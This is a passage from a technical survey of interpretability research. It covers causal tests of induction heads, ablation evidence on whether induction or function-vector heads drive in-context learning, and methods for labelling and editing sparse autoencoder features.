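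The researchers preferred version 4, even though it scored five points lower than version 3, because it ruled out much more and so allowed a more demanding test. Version 3 adds only that four heads matter in some way, while version 4 describes what three of them do. In the first layer, every copy of "Democratic" has the same token encoding, so attending to an earlier copy should have the same effect as attending to the current one. The researchers therefore computed what the three heads would output if they attended only to the current token, kept that part for the queries, and took the rest of their output from another text.

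Redwood Research gives the result as 86% in its summary, but its account of the work also includes a figure of 89%. The higher figure comes from an additional version that corrects the description of head 0.0, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I", and it also behaves unusually after "a" and "an". This version sorts positions into typical and atypical ones and swaps attention patterns only within each group.

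Other small models have parts that the two-head account leaves out. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies a model with two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and counts a head that attends to the current token as part of the model's induction circuit.

### A higher score can mean a vaguer claim

A hypothesis that every path through the network matters would recover 100% without explaining anything. Ranking versions 3 and 4 by score alone would put the one that explains less first.

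The post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tests the method on small programs whose workings are known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and hypotheses that got more of the order wrong did worse under scrubbing, as they should. Another compared 1/x with 1/y to find which was smaller. The hypothesis that it simply checked whether x was larger than y passed perfectly, because the two calculations always give the same answer for positive numbers. Scrubbing could have distinguished the two calculations only if the hypothesis had also made claims about the intermediate steps.

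The way researchers average the loss matters too. Redwood Research had compared average losses, in which better and worse predictions can cancel out. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, retested similar hypotheses on the same kind of two-layer model with a stricter score. They measured the size of the change in loss at every token, regardless of direction.

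One of their examples mentions "Newport Folk" and later "Newport Jazz". At the second "Newport", the intact model uses induction and wrongly predicts "Folk". A model with weakened induction has lower loss here, which would make the hypothesis look better on average loss even though it fails to reproduce the intact model's behaviour.

With the stricter score, and on all tokens instead of a selected set, the simple account explained 28.2%. Adding the first layer's effect on individual tokens raised this to 48.6%, and matching on three tokens raised it to 55.2%. The largest remaining gap pointed to a second behaviour, in which head 1.5 copies words that tend to recur, such as names, without needing a matching token before them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this "parroting", and allowing for it raised the score to 73.5%. Calling head 1.5 an induction head is therefore correct but incomplete,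 and a test restricted to repeated random sequences would not have revealed the parroting.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the texts and scores differ. But in both studies, the simple account left most of the effect unexplained, and similar additions improved it. Buck Shlegeris later wrote that the results showed induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed". In another comment, the research team regretted having assumed they knew how to interpret the scores.

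### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Ablating a component of a finished model tests whether the model needs it at that point in training, as Barez and colleagues note. Ablation doesn't show how the circuit formed. To study that, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) introduced clamping in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* Clamping fixes chosen activations at the values a finished circuit would give them while the rest of the network learns.

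They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences that pair images of handwritten characters with labels. After "A 0 B 1 A", for example, the network should answer "0". The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network couldn't memorise them. For a long time it guessed between the two labels in the sequence, and its accuracy stayed near 50%. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

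The researchers used a network with a single active head in its second layer and clamped different parts of the circuit to find out which ones caused the delay.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 training steps |
| Where the previous-token head attends | Everything else | Much the same |
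| The previous-token head's attention and output | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching queries to keys | Close to smooth |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

They conclude that the abrupt change comes from three parts learning together: the previous-token head, the match between queries and keys, and copying. A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how this could happen. Suppose the network's output is the product abc, where each number stands for the progress of one part, and the target is T. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to

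(T − abc) · bc

Each of a, b and c barely changes while the other two are close to zero, so the loss stays on a plateau. As all three grow, each speeds up the others. If b and c are clamped at their final values, a changes at a rate that depends only on how far a is from its final value, and the loss falls smoothly.

Most earlier explanations focused on the previous-token head and the match, but experiments that changed the data give evidence that copying matters too. Adding more kinds of character slowed learning of the match but not of copying, while adding more labels slowed only copying. Either change delayed the formation of the whole circuit.

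Clamping is strong evidence about which parts can delay each other, but it also gives the network cleaner inputs than it would have in ordinary training. The task is also much simpler than language. In an even simpler setting, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a network to 19 adjustable quantities, three of which make up the idealised induction circuit. Training only those three produced the circuit slightly faster than training all 19. The simple account can therefore be sufficient for a small enough problem, though it was far from sufficient for web text.

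Even on the character task, the finished network differed from the textbook pair of heads. Several second-layer heads did the same job. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head alone was enough to reach about 98% accuracy. Three previous-token heads fed the induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing. The values also depended on first-layer heads, contrary to the claim that they come only from the token itself.

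*Patterning* (2026) intervenes on the formation of induction heads in language models by changing how much selected tokens count in training. Reducing the weight of tokens that favour induction almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while raising it made them form sooner and attend more strongly to the matching token. This shows that the training data is a cause of the circuit, but doesn't test how the circuit works once it exists. The model was also small, with 3 million parameters, as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) notes.

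### When the same head does something else

A head's role in the network can also change while its computation stays much the same. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained similar networks on sequences in which each character always had the same label. The networks first learned to find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label, which is induction. Later they instead remembered each character's label and copied that label from wherever it appeared in the sequence.

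The switch happened mainly in the first layer, where previous-token heads began attending to their own position instead. To check this, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network. This barely changed the network's behavior in any version from after the circuit had formed. The second-layer heads that had performed induction were therefore doing nearly the same computation under the new strategy, but on different inputs. Whether such a head is an induction head depends on the heads before it as well as on its own weights.

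The researchers also removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, values and queries separately at the end of training. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% for the keys and 59.3% for the values, but only to 95.4% for the queries (chance was 50%). In Redwood Research's language model, replacing the first layer's contribution to the queries did much more damage than replacing its contribution to the values. The two networks used different strategies, so the contrast doesn't settle how induction itself is wired, but it does mean that the sources of queries, keys and values have to be tested in each network.

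### Causal tests in larger models

Evidence from larger models supports the role of previous-token heads, but most experiments test less of the account than Redwood's did. *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, the study of off-by-one addition, also ablated the previous-token heads in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The model reverted almost completely to ordinary addition, as expected if later heads depend on information about the preceding token.

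*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated eight or nine previous-token heads in two models with about a billion parameters. Accuracy on synthetic induction fell to zero in both, while ablating matched random heads didn't reduce it. But both models performed the task poorly even before ablation, with accuracies of only 4.05% in Pythia and 1.00% in OLMo. In OLMo, ablating random heads raised accuracy by 1.20 points, a larger change than the one-point fall from ablating the previous-token heads, so the Pythia result is more convincing.

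The standard account makes a sharper prediction for masked diffusion models, which fill in missing tokens and can use text on both sides of a gap. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) finds one set of first-layer heads that attends to the token before the gap and another that attends to the token after it. Mean-ablating either set caused the largest drops in induction. When the two sides of the gap favoured different answers, removing one set moved the prediction towards the answer favoured by the other set's side. This supports the standard idea of matching a neighbouring token, and the shift between answers is harder to attribute to general damage than a drop in accuracy would be.

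Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested cases in which one matching token isn't enough to predict the next. They built long sequences from shuffled blocks such as "b c a" and "c b a", in which "c" is followed by different tokens. Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the 3-billion-parameter model much worse at the task, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

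Saanum and colleagues looked for the heads that let some induction heads attend to the successor from the right kind of block. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they ablated head 13-4, which attends to the previous token. On the standard account, a later induction head should then have trouble finding successors at all. Head 14-3 in the next layer still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the one from the right block. They infer that head 13-4 passes on information about several earlier tokens, not just the last one, which fits the longer matches in Redwood's refined hypotheses. Other previous-token heads may have kept the basic match working, so the experiment doesn't show that this match works without previous-token heads.

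The heads that make up the circuit can also change as a model trains. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) measured how much more heads attend to induction targets than they would if they spread their attention evenly. In OLMoE, a language model that uses only part of its network for each token, the two most selective heads when the circuit formed scored 165 and 156 times the even baseline. By the end of training, they scored 3 times and 1 times the baseline. Attention scores don't establish what either head contributed, but an ablation of the finished model would have missed whatever role the two heads played earlier.

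## Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use its prompt to make better predictions, without changing its weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most of it, in transformers of any size. This claim is much broader than the claim that two heads can complete "Dursley", because in-context learning also includes picking up a new task from a few examples. The results of later ablation studies seemed to conflict, partly because the studies measured different things.

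Researchers use two measures. One is the token-loss difference,

L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

where L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the model's average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The difference is positive if the model predicts later tokens better. The other measure is few-shot accuracy. The prompt gives some examples of a task, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the researcher counts how often the model completes it correctly. Olsson and colleagues chose the loss difference because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they noted that it also doesn't isolate any particular behaviour.

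### The original case

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed at the same time. In one-layer models, which have no induction heads, the loss difference stayed small. This evidence is correlational, and models that shared a dataset were trained on it in the same order, so some other change at that point in training could explain both the rise and the induction heads.

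They then changed the architecture. In Olsson and colleagues' "smeared key" models, a head doesn't need an earlier layer to supply the preceding token, because it can mix neighbouring keys directly:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual, as the induction hypothesis predicts. But the change would also help any other mechanism that uses the preceding token, so these results don't distinguish induction heads from such mechanisms.

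The strongest evidence came from ablations. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the loss difference seemed to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models, so they rated the evidence for those models as weaker.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
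| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues also gave examples of induction heads in large models doing more than literal copying. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copied repeated random tokens, but also attended to the matching words when the same text appeared in English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in a made-up classification task. These examples make a broader role for induction heads plausible, but don't show how much of in-context learning the heads account for. Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative was that other mechanisms, also built from heads in different layers, form in large models at the same time as induction heads and together contribute more to in-context learning.

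One of their own results suggests that the loss difference doesn't capture all of in-context learning. After the abrupt rise, the difference was about 0.4 nats in every model, from a two-layer transformer to the largest. Few-shot performance improves a great deal with size, so the two can't be measuring quite the same ability.

### Function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with another possible cause of in-context learning, the attention heads whose outputs form function vectors. A function vector is a summary of a task, built from the outputs of a few of these heads. Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that inserting a function vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms even when its prompt contains no examples of them.

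Yin and Steinhardt gave two scores to every head in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, which had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters.

The induction score uses sequences of 50 random tokens followed by an exact copy. For each token in the copy, the researchers measured how much attention the head paid to the token that followed it in the original. The score is the average of these values over 1,000 sequences, as a share of the head's total attention.

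The function-vector score comes from an intervention with three steps:

1. Record the head's average output over many prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

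As a formula, for a right answer y,

function-vector score = p(y | shuffled prompt, head := task average) − p(y | shuffled prompt)

averaged over prompts and tasks. It is a restoring patch that uses an average activation instead of one from a single clean run.

The heads that ranked highest on the two scores were largely different. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

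### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used for scoring. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, as earlier studies had found.

The correlation between the scores makes the second result hard to interpret. In a model with 1,024 heads, a function-vector head at the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores ranks roughly between 51st and 102nd. A researcher who ablates the top 10% of heads by induction score will therefore also remove many function-vector heads, and can't tell which kind caused the damage.

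To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion. They removed the heads with the highest induction scores but skipped any in the top 2% by function-vector score, taking the next heads on the list instead. They did the reverse for function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

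This is good evidence that most high-scoring induction heads aren't needed for these tasks while the main function-vector heads are intact. It is weaker evidence about the heads that score highly on both measures. Exclusion leaves those heads intact in both experiments, so their effect isn't counted for either group. They may matter because they match and copy, because they carry task information, or both.

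The comparison also somewhat favors function-vector heads, because researchers choose them for their effect on few-shot answers but choose induction heads for where they attend in random text. Function-vector heads are therefore more likely to affect few-shot answers, even on new tasks. Yin and Steinhardt's result shows that the induction score is a poor way to find the heads that matter for few-shot accuracy, but it doesn't rule out that some of those heads use a more flexible form of induction.

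### The two measures give different answers

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference with the same exclusions. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads now had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. The ranking of the two mechanisms therefore depended on which outcome they measured. They consider this the main reason their conclusion differed from Olsson and colleagues'.

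Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the test in three models of a newer design, each with a reference size of 3 billion parameters. One was a standard transformer, another started shallow and gained layers during training by copying existing ones, and the third applied a block of layers twice in each forward pass. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance but less for the loss difference.

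Ablating function-vector heads raised the loss on fairly early tokens, and the damage then levelled off. Ablating induction heads did less damage early on, but the damage grew with position. In the standard model, function-vector heads remained the more important of the two even for late tokens, but ablating them changed the loss difference less than ablating induction heads did.

For example, suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500.

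| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Function-vector heads ablated | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Induction heads ablated | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

The first ablation does more harm at both positions, but the harm is equal, so the loss difference doesn't change. An ablation can even raise the loss difference if it damages early predictions more than late ones. Olsson and colleagues saw something similar when they ablated most of the other heads in their small models. They suggested that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context, so damaging the model's use of general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute.

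The loss difference is still a reasonable measure of how much a model gains from a longer text, but it is a mistake to treat an effect on this measure as an effect on few-shot learning.

### Tasks where the answer can be copied

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy directly and still found a large role for induction heads. They mean-ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads from the same layers.

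In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it had to distinguish fruit–animal pairs from furniture–profession pairs. The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 3% of induction heads ablated | Induction attention blocked in the same heads | Random 3% ablated |
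|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks. When they ablated induction heads making up 1% of all heads in Llama-3-8B, the benefit of having examples fell by 63.8% on a task about whether sentences are subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a hate-speech task, though, ablating induction heads wasn't clearly worse than ablating random ones.

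They didn't exclude function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt's objection applies. But overlap may not fully explain the result. Ablating 1% of heads, about ten in Llama-3-8B, lowered accuracy on the letter task from 91.3% to 59.7%. In most of Yin and Steinhardt's models, a group that small would contain none of the top function-vector heads, though neither study measured the overlap in Llama-3-8B.

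The tasks may also explain part of the difference. In the letter and word-pair tasks, the answer is a label that already appears in the prompt, so a head that finds a similar example can copy its label. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks ask for a word that needn't appear in the examples, such as an antonym.

In the blocking experiment in the table, Crosbie and Shutova tried to test the induction pattern itself. They stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones, rather than removing a whole head. In many cases accuracy fell about as far as with full ablation, and in InternLM2-20B it fell further. This shows that the heads' contribution depends on that attention pattern, but not that the heads use it for copying. In these prompts a label always follows a colon, so blocking attention from the last colon to tokens that followed earlier colons hides the labels, which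 a function-vector head may also need.

Induction heads have a clearer role when the whole task is to copy. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B examples of 14-letter lists, each repeated once, and then a new list to repeat. Ablating induction heads impaired recall more than ablating random heads. Matching earlier tokens in the prompt also helps in the sequence tasks on which Saanum and colleagues reduced two Qwen models to chance.

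An induction head can have a large effect on copying even when another component matters as much or more. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, zero-ablated the top induction head in each of eight small models and measured how well the model completed a repeated sequence. In three models, this did more damage than ablating any of 24 random heads, but in the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not significant. Ablating the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as ablating the head. In Pythia-70M, the score fell by 2.16 when the MLP was ablated and by 1.41 when the head was ablated.

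An MLP is a much larger part of the network than one head, so the comparison is uneven. It still shows why ablating a head can establish that the head contributes without establishing that it is the main mechanism. Saldaña Ulloa therefore concludes only that induction circuits are causally involved in in-context learning, not that attention matters more than the MLPs.

The induction score may also miss some heads that copy. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe "concept induction heads", which copy whole words or phrases by meaning. They report that these heads are responsible for tasks such as word-by-word translation, while ordinary induction heads are vital for copying nonsense tokens. When they ablated the ordinary heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Random sequences have no phrases to match by meaning,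 so a head that specialises in copying concepts could score poorly on them. Ablating heads chosen by that score tests only token-level induction, which is narrower than the approximate matching Olsson and colleagues had in mind.

### What function-vector heads contribute

Yin and Steinhardt also found some evidence that function-vector heads are sufficient to convey a task. They added up the average outputs of the top 2% of these heads and inserted the result into prompts with shuffled answers. This restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling in most of the models, though not in Pythia-2.8B. But the claim that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning also needs qualifying.

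*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models on prompts in which four labelled pairs of numbers illustrate a hidden rule. Wang chose candidate heads mainly by how strongly their direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels, then tested each by intervention. Some heads supported the right answer ("writers") and others opposed it ("cancellers"). Zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type.

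In Pythia-410M, the effects of the writers and the cancellers almost balanced on one type of rule. Removing the writers reduced the model's preference for the right label by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29, and removing both left it about the same. A researcher who only ablated both groups together could have concluded that these heads did nothing. The roles also depend on the task. One group of cancellers from the number task supported the right answer when the model had to produce antonyms.

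A function vector also need not represent a task independently of the prompt's format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonym and synonym, from prompts in several formats. In four Llama and Qwen models, a relation's vector from open-ended questions was nearly perpendicular to its vector from multiple-choice questions.

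They then tried to make Llama-3.1-70B give an antonym for "salty". A vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with one. Function-vector heads can therefore cause correct answers while carrying information about the prompt's format as well as the relation.

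### What the ablations support

The original sentence, "induction heads cause in-context learning", leaves out which heads, measure, models and ablation are meant. For trained models, the evidence supports narrower claims.

| Heads ablated | Ablation | Measure | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Removing the head | Token-loss difference | Olsson and colleagues' small models without MLPs | Almost all of it comes from these heads |
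| High induction score, outside the top 2% for function vectors | Mean | Few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks | Yin and Steinhardt's models above 1 billion parameters | About the same drop as for random heads |
| High induction score, outside the top 2% for function vectors | Mean | Token-loss difference | Yin and Steinhardt's models above 345 million parameters | A larger drop than for function-vector heads |
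| High function-vector score, outside the top 2% for induction | Mean | Few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks | Yin and Steinhardt's models above 1 billion parameters | A substantial drop |
| Top 3% by induction score, with no exclusion | Mean | Accuracy at labelling letter and word patterns | Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B | A drop of 4 to 40 percentage points, usually much more than for random heads |

The evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning is stronger than it was in 2022, because it now includes causal evidence from models with billions of parameters, at least for copying, labelling patterns and the loss difference. None of these results shows that induction heads account for most in-context learning in a large model. That share is hard to define when components compensate for each other or work only in combination.

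### Does few-shot learning need induction heads to develop?

Induction heads could matter during training even if the finished model can do without most of them. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores then fell. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads were strong.

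Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may implement both mechanisms, and that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads to other uses. Observing changes in scores can't establish whether one mechanism depends on the other, so other researchers intervened on training.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a way to make training reward copying less. The researchers trained two models, with a billion parameters each, on the same text. For one model, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the text. These tokens, 31.7% of the total, stayed in the model's input, but its predictions of them didn't affect its training.

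By the end of training, this model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences. In a shorter run, leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying, so the drop was due to which tokens were left out.

The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital. Average accuracy was 19.5% for the model with less copying and 20.6% for the ordinary one. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers chose examples that didn't contain the right answer, the model with less copying did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. On three sentence-level tasks, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, which suggests that it had mostly been repeating labels from the prompt.

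The loss difference gave the opposite impression, rising suddenly in the ordinary model and getting worse over training in the other. When the researchers used only positions where copying couldn't predict the token, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models didn't differ significantly. The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to reflect the start of copying more than the start of in-context learning in general.

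Few-shot learning of this kind can evidently develop without the usual burst of induction heads. The altered model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so it is still an open question whether this learning can develop without any. Function-vector heads also formed in the altered model and still mattered for these tasks.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, took the opposite approach and encouraged induction. They mixed snippets into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens again or, for comparison, by the same tokens in reverse order. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size used the same amount of training compute.

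At the two smaller sizes, the snippet-trained models had slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, than models trained only on natural text. Few-shot performance hardly changed. On standard benchmarks, the best snippet-trained model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 23.9, and the model trained only on natural text scored 23.6. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model did clearly better on 19 simple tasks of the kind used to study function vectors.

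Sabry and Belz conclude that making a mechanism more visible doesn't make the model depend on it. Results from the smaller models support this, but the largest models are a poor test of it because the one trained only on natural text had higher early peaks in induction score. It also had 12 selected heads with positive scores, compared with 6 in the model trained on repeated snippets. The snippets replaced some natural text, and the models trained on them were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size, which could have hidden a benefit from induction.

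Sabry and Belz's ablations show that induction heads still contributed to task performance. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text, removing the top induction heads in each layer lowered the score on the 19 tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. For the model trained on repeated snippets, the figures were 14.5% and 2.6%. Sabry and Belz think the drop was smaller because the snippets had spread induction over more heads, which could compensate for one another. But at this size, the snippet-trained model also had fewer heads with positive induction scores to remove. They didn't exclude function-vector heads either, so some of the drop in both models may have come from removing those.

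How a model acquires its layers can also change how much it relies on induction. Kapl and colleagues grew a model by copying layers, and its 12 strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from only four heads in the original shallow network. They compared it with a standard transformer trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. When they ablated larger shares of the induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown model than in the standard one.

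## What happens to a feature's label when the feature is edited?

The label on a sparse autoencoder's feature usually comes from the texts on which the feature is most active, whereas an induction head's name describes what the head does. A feature's label may describe the texts badly, which looking at more texts would reveal. It may also describe the texts well but give the wrong idea of how the feature affects the output, which a researcher can find out only by editing the feature.

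### Writing and scoring a label

*Case Study*, an online assessment of sparse autoencoder features, points out that it would be circular to cite the passages that suggested a label as evidence for it. Researchers therefore score labels on new text. A judge, usually another language model, sees the label but not the activations and predicts which new passages will activate the feature. The score measures how often the predictions are right.

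*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for feature labels. Support is weak if a label rests only on selected activating examples, and moderate if it predicts activation on unseen examples with and without the concept. Support is stronger if the label also holds up on hard negatives and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

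A hard negative is a text that resembles the concept without expressing it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents find features for given concepts. For the concept "Portuguese text", it uses English passages about the Portuguese language as hard negatives. It measures how well a feature separates positive texts from controls by AUROC, the chance that a random positive text has a higher activation than a random control, with ties counting as half.

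Suppose a feature is equally active on Portuguese text and on English text about Portuguese, and inactive on everything else. Its AUROC for the label "Portuguese text" is 1 against unrelated controls. If half the controls are hard negatives, in this case English text about Portuguese, the AUROC falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Only the second test shows that the label is too narrow.

Wording is a common source of such errors. Tiwari and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues in which features that seemed to represent reasoning often tracked words typical of reasoning. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, guarded against this when they looked for features that distinguish a model's default assistant from the characters it plays. They changed the instruction "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as", and discarded features that were then active in fewer than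 40% of samples.

A label can also fail because the feature is inactive when the concept is present. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one cause, absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over part of a general feature's role. For instance, a feature for cities might be inactive on "Paris" because a separate Paris feature also carries the information that Paris is a city. Reading the passages where a feature is most active can't reveal this problem, since they leave out the cases where it is inactive.

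### Random networks and larger dictionaries

Even a label with a high score may reflect the structure of the text more than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders for trained transformers with those for transformers with random weights. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the two sets of autoencoders had similar average interpretability scores in several settings.

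A random transformer still gives each token its own encoding, and its layers don't necessarily erase the differences. An autoencoder could therefore find a feature that is active on the word "bridge", and the label "bridge" would be correct even though the network has learned nothing about bridges. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score is not, by itself, evidence of learned computation, and that a random network is a useful control. It doesn't show that labels in trained networks are wrong.

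Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Autoencoders with a frozen random encoder or decoder did about as well as fully trained ones at probing and at editing the model's behaviour, according to Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that training found the right dictionary either.

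Whether a feature appears at all can also depend on the size of dictionary the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues found that about a third of a larger autoencoder's features were missing from a smaller one. In other cases, one feature splits into several. A small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation, while a larger one has separate features for commas and full stops. All three labels could score well, so the scores can't be used to tell which of these features, if any, the network uses. A label should therefore be reported with its model, layer and dictionary.

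### Editing a feature without changing anything else

To find out what a feature does, a researcher has to change it and leave the rest of the activation alone. This takes some care because an autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly. Let h be the activation, z the coefficients that the encoder computes from it, D the matrix whose columns are the decoder's directions, and b a constant. The reconstruction is b + Dz, and the error is the part of h that it misses:

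e = h − (b + Dz)

Therefore h = b + Dz + e, however poor the reconstruction is. The researcher now replaces z with new coefficients z′ and keeps b and e as they were:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Lamsiyah and colleagues call this an error-preserving edit. Changing only feature j, whose direction is d_j, adds (z′_j − z_j)d_j to the activation. The three usual tests differ only in the new value, z′_j.

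| Test | New value of the feature | Edited activation | What a change in output supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | h − z_j d_j | The output depends on what the feature was contributing |
| Steering | z_j + α | h + α d_j | A push along the direction can change the output |
| Natural swap | Its value s on another input | h + (s − z_j) d_j | The feature's ordinary variation affects the output |

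If the researcher inserts b + Dz′ instead, the edit also removes e. Suppose a model's logit difference is normally 3.0, falls to 2.2 when the unedited reconstruction replaces its activation, and falls to 2.0 when a feature is also ablated. Ablating the feature accounts for only 0.2 of the total drop of 1.0. A null edit, with z′ = z, makes the problem visible, because an error-preserving edit then returns h exactly, whereas inserting b + Dz′ still removes e.

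The error can easily be larger than the edit. In the autoencoder that Tiwari and colleagues used, the error's squared length was about 0.21 of the activation's, so its length was about 46% of the activation's. One of their main edits removed only 5.7% of the activation's length, so dropping the error would have made an unintended change about eight times as large as the intended one.

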